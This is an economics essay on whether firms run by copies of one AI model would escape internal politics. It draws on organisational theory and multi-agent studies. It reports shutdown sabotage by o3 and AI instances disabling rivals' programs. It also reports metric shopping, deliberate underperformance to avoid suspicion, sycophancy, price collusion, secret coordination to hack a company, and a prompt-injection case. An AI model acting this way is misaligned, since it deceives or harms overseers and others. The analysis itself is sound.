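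Some conflicts are also harder to settle without pay. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that payments help people keep informal agreements inside firms. In Milgrom's example, the firm could pay an engineer $10,000 to accept a remote posting. Payment wouldn't persuade an AI instance that cares about its task and has no use for money.

Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas designers may be able to train an AI agent not to shirk by choosing its rewards. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds that an AI might not need to feel boredom. But Sotala warns that emulated people might cooperate no better than people do now. Removing laziness would also do little to reduce lobbying.

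Competition for promotion could return through the way a firm improves its AI. Shulman describes training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. For an instance that wanted its own line to continue, this would be a promotion contest with very high stakes. Patel considers something similar for whole departments, which might get more capital and computing power if they perform well. Even if no instance cared about winning, a firm that selected on reported results would tend to keep instances that exaggerate.

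Whether AI managers would seek status is uncertain, because companies train models partly on approval. Hadfield and Koh describe a common method that trains a model to give answers that human evaluators would probably score highly. According to Arbel and colleagues, one version of ChatGPT became so sycophantic that it encouraged users to pursue dangerous ideas. An AI division head with this habit might tell headquarters what headquarters wants to hear. The habit might not be a private stake, but headquarters would still be acting on a slanted report.

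The best evidence on job security comes from tests of whether models resist being switched off. Arbel and colleagues report that o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models' self-concern extends to their copies. If so, an instance might not mind stopping while other copies continue, which would help an AI firm. But a model might resist shutdown only to finish its task, in which case the existence of other copies might not make it more willing to stop.

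An instance that did care about its post could not leave for another employer. For Milgrom's engineer, the cost of changing jobs limited the possible loss to $30,000, but nothing would limit the instance's loss in this way.

### Can designers choose shared goals?

A firm has to hire people with the interests they already have, but designers can influence what an AI agent pursues. They could train and instruct every instance to serve the whole firm, and never compare divisions' results when deciding which instances to copy or shut down. An instance told to run the cloud division would then treat that job as an assignment, and would give up its chips whenever another division could use them better. If this worked, it would meet all three conditions, and no human firm can do the same with its staff.

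Training might not reliably give the copies the goals the firm intends. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI agent to writing a contract, because designers can't specify rewards for every circumstance and so can't be sure what the agent has learned to pursue. Further training can also have surprising effects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. If a firm trained two copies further for different jobs, their values could diverge in ways nobody intended. Patel expects the copies in an automated firm to be highly specialised, so this risk applies to the firm he describes.

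A mistake that every copy shared would not cause internal politics. If all the copies wrongly valued growth above profit, they would agree with each other and so have no reason to lobby, although the owners would lose money.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, that a firm that kept its copies alike by relying on brief copies of one central mind would innovate much less. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A firm could keep its specialists running and correct their values when they drift, but Hanson expects this to be expensive because values may not be separable from the rest of a mind.

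Hanson also doubts that shared values bring much benefit, since property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains from coordination cheaply. But he concedes that copies trained for the same range of tasks would coordinate a bit better. He was writing about emulated human brains, and the values of an AI model may be easier to adjust than those of an emulation, but a firm would still have to choose between specialists and interchangeable copies.

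Shared objectives also make it harder to train an instance for its particular job. Hadfield and Koh note that designers typically train today's AI agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. These are easy to measure, while a whole firm's profit changes for many reasons. If profit varies by $50 million from quarter to quarter, designers can hardly tell from it whether a change in one instance's work added $10,000. Training the instance on its own division's results would give a clearer signal, but it could also teach the instance to put that division first. Human firms face a similar choice when they decide how closely to tie a division head's pay to the division's results.

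## Do groups of AI agents in fact work without internal politics?

When AI agents with a common goal fail, the cause is usually something other than politics. They lose information when they split up a task, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But copies will sabotage each other if their instructions conflict. Some models also shape their work to please whoever grades it, which is the closest AI counterpart to an influence activity.

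### Three kinds of failure

Suppose three instances draw up a budget together and it turns out badly. They may have had conflicting aims, and would have wanted different budgets even after seeing the same figures. They may have misunderstood each other, for example because one left out a figure the others needed. Or they may all have made the same error, such as trusting a bad forecast, because they had the same training.

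Sharing every figure would have fixed the misunderstanding but not the conflicting aims. It might not have fixed the error the agents shared either, because catching that error takes a reviewer who reasons differently. Of the three problems, only conflicting aims resemble an influence cost, and they become one only if an agent has a private stake in the budget and puts effort into influencing it.

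*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents "failing incompetently" from agents that cause trouble by competently pursuing their own goals. Many of the failures it selects are cases of incompetence. A failure can also have several causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure.

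### Copies with clashing instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the clearest conflict of aims. Researchers told three instances of one model, working on the same machine, to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language. None of the instances knew at first that the others existed. The researchers observed each run for up to four hours and did 120 runs with each of several Claude models.

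Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Instances wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, disabled rivals' accounts and disguised their own code as someone else's. Having the same parameters did not prevent this, because each instance treated its own target language as the goal.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one instance had locked out the rest. In many of the successful runs, the instances worked out that they had received contradictory orders, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. The conflict was partly a misunderstanding, because each instance had mistaken a colleague's orders for hostility.

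In several runs, the Mythos 5 instances agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version performed best. The instance assigned to Rust, a fast language, looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. In its written reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The others lost the contest and gave up their assignments.

This is very close to lobbying. The Rust instance tried to win by choosing the evidence, as a division head might by helping to write the questions for a market study. It had no salary or career to protect, but its assignment gave it enough reason to tilt the decision. However, the example comes from a handful of runs, and speed may have been a sensible basis for the choice anyway.

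In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents behaved in a way that looks like rent-seeking. They had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and when they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The extra requests couldn't increase the system's capacity. But the agents also shared an error, since they all hit on the same tactic. Anthropic suggests that a forum for agreeing on rules might prevent such failures.

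### Agents with different roles and a common goal

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied agents that have different roles but work together. They excluded systems whose agents compete for resources, so their results can't show whether AI divisions would fight over a budget, but do show what can go wrong when agents aren't set up to compete.

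The researchers compared AI organizations with single agents on 12 tasks, using five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In each task, ethical behaviour could get in the way of business success. Ten tasks asked an AI consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers based these on actions by American federal agencies against companies, such as one over discriminatory lending. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal.

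In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coding agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

With Anthropic's Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. An AI grader rated the ethics of the consultancy proposals on a seven-point scale, using principles that Anthropic has published for its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found those from organizations less ethical.

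Some agents in the consultancies refused to take part or raised ethical concerns. Their colleagues ignored them, stopped emailing them and passed the work among themselves, so the agent writing the proposal was less likely to refuse. In a human firm, this might look like a faction excluding its opponents.

Shen and colleagues blame the agents' poor coordination and the way they split up the work. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did that job and left out ethics. In one software run, an agent that had built a fairly balanced way of ranking articles approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation, without mentioning that the two conflicted. An agent engaged in office politics would presumably have defended its own work.

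This explanation comes from reading transcripts and may be incomplete. An agent trying to finish a proposal and one trying to stop it have conflicting aims, and more emails might not have resolved that conflict. But neither agent had a budget or promotion to win in the experiment, so the exclusion is weak evidence of influence activities.

The problem also shrank with a newer model. The table shows how far organizations differed from single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

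| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in two settings but did not change in the third. The business advantage of working as an organization disappeared in the same two settings. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly.

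Shen and colleagues also varied how many agents in a consultancy had instructions to ignore ethics. Many of the organizations with the best combinations of business and ethics scores consisted entirely of agents with those instructions or entirely of agents without them. This gives some support to the idea that agents work better together when they share aims, even bad ones.

### Why larger teams run into trouble

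A broader study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of AI agents working in teams. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the 14 types of failure they found, which fall into three groups: faulty system design, "inter-agent misalignment" and poor checking of results. The second group includes conflicting objectives, which resemble internal politics, but it also includes communication failures and agents working from different versions of a project, so we can't tell from the size of the group how common conflict was.

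Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that even sophisticated individuals can fail badly in a flawed organization.

Adding agents doesn't always help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found diminishing returns from coordination when a single agent already did the task well. It also found that errors tended to spread further when no central agent checked the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew. Those studies attribute this to repeated work, too little variety and coordination overhead. None of these causes requires agents to have private interests, so a fall in a human firm's productivity as it grows is poor evidence of politics on its own.

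Anthropic saw similar problems when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build an online fantasy game. As the groups grew, older models merged a smaller share of their code changes into the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. This is a simple way to avoid overwriting another agent's work, so it need not mean the agents were guarding territory. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Making one agent the chief executive made little difference.

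The same research contains examples of shared errors. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

Agents can also withhold information without meaning to. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. No agent stood to gain from withholding what it knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85 percent of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

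Very large teams of agents can succeed with good tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done.

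This shows that copies can cooperate on a huge scale, but they had little to lobby for in this task. A computer checks each step of a proof, so an agent can't get a bad step accepted by winning over the leader. No such check exists when a firm chooses between a better product next year and a discovery in ten years.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that AI agents don't defend status or form informal coalitions, but fail by losing context and repeating each other's errors. That fits most of the evidence from agents with common goals. But Liu's theory assumes the absence of status and coalitions from the start, and the fight over programming languages shows that agents can defend their own work fiercely when their instructions conflict.

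### AI managers

Anthropic tested an AI chief executive in Project Vend, in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop lost money at first, and employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value.

Anthropic then gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to put it under more pressure to perform. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, though The Decoder reports that the boss struggled with authority. The shop became profitable, but Anthropic had also introduced newer models and better tools, so the hierarchy may not have caused the improvement.

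The tungsten cube case is more relevant to influence costs. The employees had a private stake in low prices, and Claudius gave in to them although it had no such stake. Any customer, supplier or owner who can talk to an AI firm's decision makers could still lobby them.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models, most of them small, on moving money between a company's business units. Each model heard from four advisers, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, who had different priorities and private information. The models sometimes simply sided with one adviser or ignored what had happened in earlier rounds.

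If the chief executive of a human firm sides with one adviser, that might suggest successful lobbying. In this test, a single model produced the advisers' views and the decision in one go, so no adviser could lobby. The test shows that a chief executive can unduly favour one department without any politics, but it can't show whether separate AI advisers would slant their advice.

AI managers can also divide money badly when nobody asks for more. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes experiments in which one agent split a project's budget among others. The projects turned out better when this agent only estimated how much each task would gain from extra money and left the split to an algorithm. The difference was larger when money was tight. A firm could adopt this method, but if the agents receiving the money supplied the estimates, they could exaggerate just as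 human division heads can.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also propose treating an AI agent as if it maximised the payment for its work minus the cost of computing, because its provider profits from the difference. Their evidence is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did worse on complex tasks after changes meant to save computing. This is weak evidence that agents themselves have that goal, and the private stake could instead be the provider's. A provider that lowers quality to save computing creates a principal-agent problem for an AI firm, but this needn't put the firm's instances in conflict with each other.

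### Copies that play for separate points

Economists often study cooperation with a public goods game. Each player receives 10 points a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 percent, and the players share it equally. With four players, someone who puts in a point gets back only 0.4, while the other three gain 0.4 each. Each player ends the round with 16 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes.

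Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four instances of the same model play this game for 20 rounds. The researchers told some groups to put the common good first and others to maximise their own points, and gave the rest only the rules. They also told some groups that they were playing against themselves and others that they were playing against other AI agents.

Being copies was not enough to give the instances shared goals, which should have led them to contribute everything in every version. Contributions fell towards zero among copies of Meta's Llama 4 that had received only the rules, and settled at around 8 points among copies of Alibaba's Qwen3 with instructions to serve the common good. Knowing that the others were copies raised Sonnet 4's contributions by up to about 2.5 points when the instructions favoured the common good, but it lowered those of selfish Llama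 4 players and made no clear difference to GPT-4o's.

Free-riding in this game isn't an influence activity, because there is no decision maker to persuade. The game also scores each copy separately, so it is weak evidence of how copies would behave if a firm rewarded them jointly. But it shows that separate scores can turn copies into rivals, and that instructions can partly correct this.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, often refused to contribute, while simpler models largely cooperated. These models are old, and the truces between Mythos 5 instances suggest that newer ones may handle conflict better, at least when they can talk to each other.

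Agents with separate rewards may also cooperate against someone else. When Anthropic had three to eight agents play rival sellers, each seeking its own profit, they began to collude almost immediately. When they had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. AI division heads with separate rewards might similarly agree to pad all their budget requests, and headquarters would see no conflict between them.

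### Pleasing the evaluator

Companies train many AI models by having an automatic grader score their work. A model may learn to do what the task requires or whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

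1. The researchers made two copies of a version of the model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.
2. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
3. They compared how often the copies broke the promise. A large difference meant that the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader wanted.

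A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The researchers found a similar trend in coding tests where the preferences were about trivial points of style. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between users and company leaders changed little.

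This resembles the Chinese experiment in which graduates who knew their evaluator seem to have directed their efforts at that person. In both cases, changing what workers believe about the evaluation changes what they do. Højmark and colleagues also mention an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An employee who did this would clearly be trying to manage what the boss thought of them.

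This behavior counts as an influence activity only if the model has a private stake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might want approval for its own sake, or might seek it to protect something else, such as its current goals from further training. Either motive would give it a private stake. But a model might also have picked up the habit without wanting anything, and their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The effect on a firm's information could be the same in each case.

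Every copy of such a model would have the same tendency, which could harm the firm. If headquarters graded each instance on its own division's results, the instances' interests would conflict. If they all shared one grade, they might together make the whole firm look better than it is.

The experiment is good evidence that training can produce this behaviour, but not that the behaviour is common in AI products. The o3 versions had no safety training, and each worked alone on a task, with no colleagues to outdo or budget to win.

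### The missing experiment

Training agents in groups could strengthen or weaken these tendencies. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident that OpenAI researchers revealed in August 2026. OpenAI agents were meant to work separately but secretly coordinated to hack another company. OpenAI partly blames training in which agents learn to work under another agent's direction.

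Anderson expects other problems if developers instead reward each agent for its own contribution. Agents might let others do the work, claim credit deceptively, or hide what they are doing so that nobody else can take credit for it. These are all forms of office politics, but among AI agents they are so far only predictions.

Some evidence suggests that such behaviour depends on training. Anderson describes a simulated market in which Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. However, these agents ran competing businesses rather than divisions of one firm.

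None of these experiments compares shared rewards with separate ones while measuring how much effort agents spend on influence. A test could adapt the laboratory experiments in which workers pressed a button to inflate their results. One instance would act as headquarters and divide a budget among several others, each running a division. The instances running divisions could use their limited computing time to do useful work or to make their forecasts look better. Researchers would reward them for the whole firm's profit in some runs and for their own division's profit in others.

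If conflicting rewards cause politics, the instances should spend much more time on their forecasts when their rewards are separate than when they are shared. Powell's model also predicts that a mix of separate and shared rewards would produce an amount in between. If the instances still polished their forecasts under fully shared rewards, the case for AI firms would be much weaker.

Telling the instances about the rewards might not be enough. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in their instructions, partly because a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. Training the instances on the different rewards would cost more but would be closer to what a firm might do. Repeating the test with a mixture of models would then show whether it helps for the agents to be copies of one model, or whether a shared reward is enough.

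## Which costs would remain, and what useful information might be lost?

A firm whose members all shared its goals would still have to gather information, pass it on and check it. It might also miss some facts that people in human firms find because they want to win an argument. Its members could also agree with each other without doing what the owners want.

### Shared goals, different information

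In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner (1972) asked how an organization without internal conflict should gather information and distribute it among its decision makers. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group whose members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may know different things. Copies of one AI model that shared the firm's goals would nearly fit this definition.

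Suppose one instance runs an AI firm's cloud division and another runs its research lab. Each week the firm has one spare batch of chips, which it can't split. The batch is worth $10 million to a division in a busy week and $4 million in a quiet one. Each division is busy half the time, independently of the other, and only the instance running it has that information. If both divisions start using the chips, their jobs interfere and the firm gets nothing from them.

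If the instances can't communicate, they do best to agree in advance that one of them, say the cloud instance, always takes the batch of chips. The firm then earns $7 million a week on average. If each instance instead took the chips only when busy, the average would fall to $5 million, because they would clash when both were busy and leave the chips idle when both were quiet.

Suppose the lab instance sends a message and takes the chips whenever it is busy, and the cloud instance takes them in all other weeks. The firm earns $10 million in weeks when the lab is busy and an average of $7 million in the rest, for an overall average of $8.5 million. The message is worth $1.5 million a week. A second message from the cloud instance would add nothing, because when both divisions are equally busy it doesn't matter which gets the chips.

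The message is worth sending only if it is cheap and quick. If the lab instance needs $2 million of computing to find out whether it will be busy, the firm should keep the fixed rule. It should also keep the rule if waiting for the message loses a fifth of the chips' value, since the firm would then earn only $6.8 million. Even though both instances are honest and share a goal, the firm still has to choose between paying for information and doing without it.

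Larger teams face the same choice. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) models a resource manager who supplies many production processes, each with its own manager. In one arrangement, the resource manager knows about every process, while each process manager knows only about their own. This takes far fewer messages than telling everyone everything.

### Why more managers don't always mean faster decisions

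Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organization by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn new information into a decision.

For example, suppose headquarters needs the total of 64 forecasts, and a manager can add one number a minute to a running total. One manager would need 64 minutes. Eight managers could each add eight forecasts in eight minutes, then combine their totals in pairs, which would take three more.

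| Managers | Minutes until the total is ready |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 8 | 11 |
| 16 | 8 |
| 32 | 7 |
| 64 | 7 |

Beyond 32 managers, extra help saves no time, because someone still has to combine the partial totals in sequence. Copying an AI model makes extra managers cheap, and Hadfield and Koh note that artificial agents can send and process information almost instantly. If each addition took a millisecond, the total would be ready in seven milliseconds. But much of management is harder to divide up than addition. For example, a firm can't plan a marketing campaign properly before it has decided what to sell.

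Delay also affects how large a firm should be. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, found that a larger organization gains by pooling different risks and by sharing information and costs, but its decisions rest on older information because processing takes time. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, found that letting lower offices make decisions allows an organization to grow larger, but only until the top office's work is worth less than it costs. The best size is smaller when conditions change faster.

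These models describe human administrators, and faster managers would raise the limit. But if an AI firm's rivals, suppliers and customers also used AI, its market might change faster too. The benefit of speed depends on how long a decision takes compared with how quickly conditions change, so an AI firm might gain less from being fast than it expects.

### Deciding what matters and checking it

Dwarkesh Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" in an automated firm, because its AIs could exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words. This would remove much of the effort of explaining things, but the firm would still have to decide which of a million customer conversations deserve the chief executive's attention.

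Patel seems to recognise this. In a footnote, he suggests that AIs might be better off communicating in tokens, the small units in which models read and write text, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into something useful. He also thinks it could be worth Google spending $100 billion a year to run its central AI chief executive, which would simulate possible strategies and analyse the whole company. If he is right, good judgement at the top would remain expensive even after copying had made ordinary work cheap.

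Checking would remain expensive too, because copies make similar mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a tenth of the errors in a plan. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would together miss only a hundredth, but two copies that overlook the same errors would still miss a tenth, so the firm would gain nothing by paying for the second review. Giving the copies different information or using a different model for the second review might help.

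Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Zhong in which each member of a chain may correct an error or introduce a new one. The members with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should come last. A copy that shares the blind spots of the AI that did the work would correct few of that AI's errors, so it would be a poor choice for the final check.

### When rivals reveal the truth

Headquarters can sometimes learn the truth from people who care only about their own interests. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts 1986) studies people who can hide evidence but can't fake it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with the lowest lifetime cost. Even if the chart is accurate, a careful buyer will wonder what the salesman left out.

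Headquarters can learn from what a division head chooses not to report. Suppose a head has an audited test score between 1 and 10 and wants headquarters to think it is high. A head with a 10 will show it. Headquarters can then infer that a head who shows nothing has at most a 9, so a head with a 9 will show that too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only a head with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it. This works if headquarters can verify the score, knows that the head has one and knows whether the head wants it to seem high or low. If the head might not have run the test, a head with a bad score can stay silent and headquarters can't tell whether there is a score to report.

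A less careful headquarters believes what it sees and doesn't think about what is missing. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that such a decision maker is better off hearing from several people with conflicting interests. If one division head shows only the flattering figures, a rival who would lose money as a result has a reason to show the rest. But the rival must have those figures and stand to lose enough from the wrong decision to object. Rivalry also helps much less if people can secretly bias the evidence, as the managers in Powell's model do.

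Members of a goal-coherent firm would have no reason to hide anything from headquarters, so headquarters could learn what they know by asking them, without this rivalry. If the firm loses useful information, it is more likely because nobody looked for it than because someone hid it.

### Why advocates may search harder

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that a firm can sometimes get more evidence from two partisans than from one neutral investigator. Suppose a firm may expand product A, expand product B or change nothing. Looking for evidence in favour of either product costs $1,000 in effort and succeeds half the time. If the firm gets evidence for only one product, it expands that one. If it gets evidence for both or neither, it changes nothing.

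The firm can't see how hard anyone has searched or write a contract that pays for good evidence. It can only pay a bonus that depends on the decision. When a neutral investigator finds evidence on both sides, the firm changes nothing, just as it would if the investigator had never searched. A bonus for that outcome would therefore also reward an investigator who did no work.

Suppose the firm therefore pays her a bonus whenever it expands either product. If she searches only for evidence in favour of A, she has a 50 percent chance of the bonus. If she also searches for evidence in favour of B, she still has a 50 percent chance of finding exactly one piece, and so of getting the bonus. Because the extra search costs her $1,000 and doesn't improve her chances, no bonus is large enough to make it worthwhile for her.

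The firm can instead hire two advocates and pay each only if their own side wins. Each has a 25 percent chance of finding evidence while the other finds none, so a $4,000 bonus just covers the $1,000 cost of a search. On average, the firm pays $2,000 in total, which is what the two searches cost.

When evidence is harder to find, one investigator can still search both sides, but hiring her is expensive. If each search succeeds 40 percent of the time, she needs a $12,500 bonus to search both sides. The firm then pays her $6,000 on average, while two advocates still cost $2,000.

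The argument depends on the firm being unable to check effort or pay for the evidence itself. The simple example also leaves out the problem that an advocate who finds evidence for the other side would rather not report it. Palumbo compares legal systems and finds that whether an unbiased investigator is preferable depends on how likely a search is to find anything. However, *Partisan Advocates* reports that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents even when their pay can depend on the information they provide.

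Firms can also save effort by choosing who searches first. Beniers and colleagues describe a model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which the production department wants to extend existing production and the sales department wants a new product. If the firm already leans towards extending production, it should let the sales department look for evidence first. The production department then needs to search only if sales finds some.

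### Could an AI firm assign advocates?

An AI firm could tell one instance to make the best case for product A and another to make the best case for B, and reward neither for winning. If designers can train AI agents not to shirk, as Hadfield and Koh suggest, the firm might need only one neutral instance, which would search both sides as instructed. Headquarters could also inspect records of the search to see how thorough it was. The bonus problem that makes advocates valuable in Dewatripont and Tirole's model would largely disappear.

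An AI firm could have internal arguments without the career interests that usually drive them. This would be an advantage over human firms, which get the benefits of rivalry together with its waste. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) argues that human firms must balance limiting wasteful influence against keeping their decisions accurate.

Still, someone would have to decide how long the assigned advocates should search. People whose jobs are at risk often search without being told to, and may notice a flaw that headquarters would not have asked about. For example, a division head who would lose a factory under a new plan has a strong reason to study its shipping costs. An AI instance with the firm's goals would report any problem it noticed with those costs, but it might not think to check them.

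Copies would also be less effective at challenging each other if they overlooked the same evidence, so an AI firm might do better to use different models. It would need to be careful about how hard it told them to argue, because instructions to win could bring back some of the slanting it wanted to avoid, much as the instance assigned to Rust in Anthropic's experiment tried to tilt the contest.

### When the managers agree but the owners don't

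Even if managers all shared the same goals, shareholders would still have a principal-agent problem with them. Patel expects the problem to get worse, because AI managers would suddenly know everything about the firm while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

Rivalry among human managers gives owners some protection. If the chief executive's favourite project is failing, a division head who lost funding to it has a reason to tell the board. This is the situation Milgrom and Roberts studied, with the board as the decision maker. A board that meets a few times a year may well need rivals to point out what it hasn't seen. If AI managers shared a goal that differed from the owners', none of them would have a reason to tell the board. Shared goals that help headquarters learn the truth could therefore make it harder for owners to learn it.

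Shared mistakes would also add up. If ten managers each misjudge a budget by $1 million in random directions, their errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about $3.2 million. If ten copies of an AI all make the same $1 million error, the total is off by $10 million.

An AI manager could fail the owners even if it wanted nothing for itself. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) assume an agent with no interests of its own and argue that it would still depart from its principal's wishes. Nobody can write down an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve customers' requests quickly may close them unresolved. The principal may also see only the agent's results, and not the information or reasoning behind them.

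In one imagined case, an agent orders supplies for a manufacturer. A seller's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival seller as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. This could happen even if all the firm's agents shared the same goals.

Owners usually try to align human managers with bonuses or shares. As Darapaneni and colleagues point out, this doesn't work on an agent with no interests, so the owners have to review its actions or limit what it can do. They offer a simple model of how much to review:

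**cost per action = (review cost × share reviewed) + (harm × share unreviewed × (1 + spread × share unreviewed))**

"Harm" is the expected damage from an unreviewed action, and "spread" measures how far errors carry over into other unreviewed actions. The table uses a review cost of $1 and a spread of 1.5, one of the paper's illustrative values.

| Expected harm | Best share to review | Cost per action at that share | Cost per action with no review |
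|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 22% | $0.73 | $0.75 |
| $0.80 | 92% | $0.99 | $2.00 |
| $1.00 | 100% | $1.00 | $2.50 |

The owners lose little by leaving the agents alone when mistakes are minor, but they should review nearly everything when mistakes are expensive. Cheaper reviews would reduce these costs. Nobody has measured the harm or the spread in a real firm.

Long chains of command can also lose some of what the owners intended. In another illustrative calculation from Darapaneni and colleagues, a 3 percent loss at each handover adds up to about 14 percent after five handovers and about 26 percent after ten. An AI firm could reduce the loss by sending the owners' original instructions to every instance, though the instances might still have to interpret them for cases the owners never considered.

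The owners could also delegate the reviewing to AI, but a copy of the managers' model might share the mistaken goal it was supposed to detect. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in a chain check its conclusions against an independent source. The owners could also use a different model as an auditor and reward it for finding faults, but that reward would encourage exaggeration.

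## Does market competition remove firms with costly internal politics?

Competition removes some firms with costly internal politics, but slowly and unreliably. Such a firm can survive for decades if it has loyal customers or large economies of scale, or if its rivals are just as political. Even within narrow industries, some human firms stay in business despite being far less efficient than others.

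### Survival without foresight

Economists have long argued that competition can make an industry efficient even if nobody in it knows how to run a firm well. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that managers can't simply pick the most profitable action when the future is uncertain, because any action might turn out well or badly. Firms that make a profit survive and the others disappear, whatever their managers intended.

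Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and an observer might think they had planned well. In the same way, a firm that promotes by seniority out of habit might outlast a rival whose managers spend their days lobbying, even if nobody in either firm has thought about influence costs.

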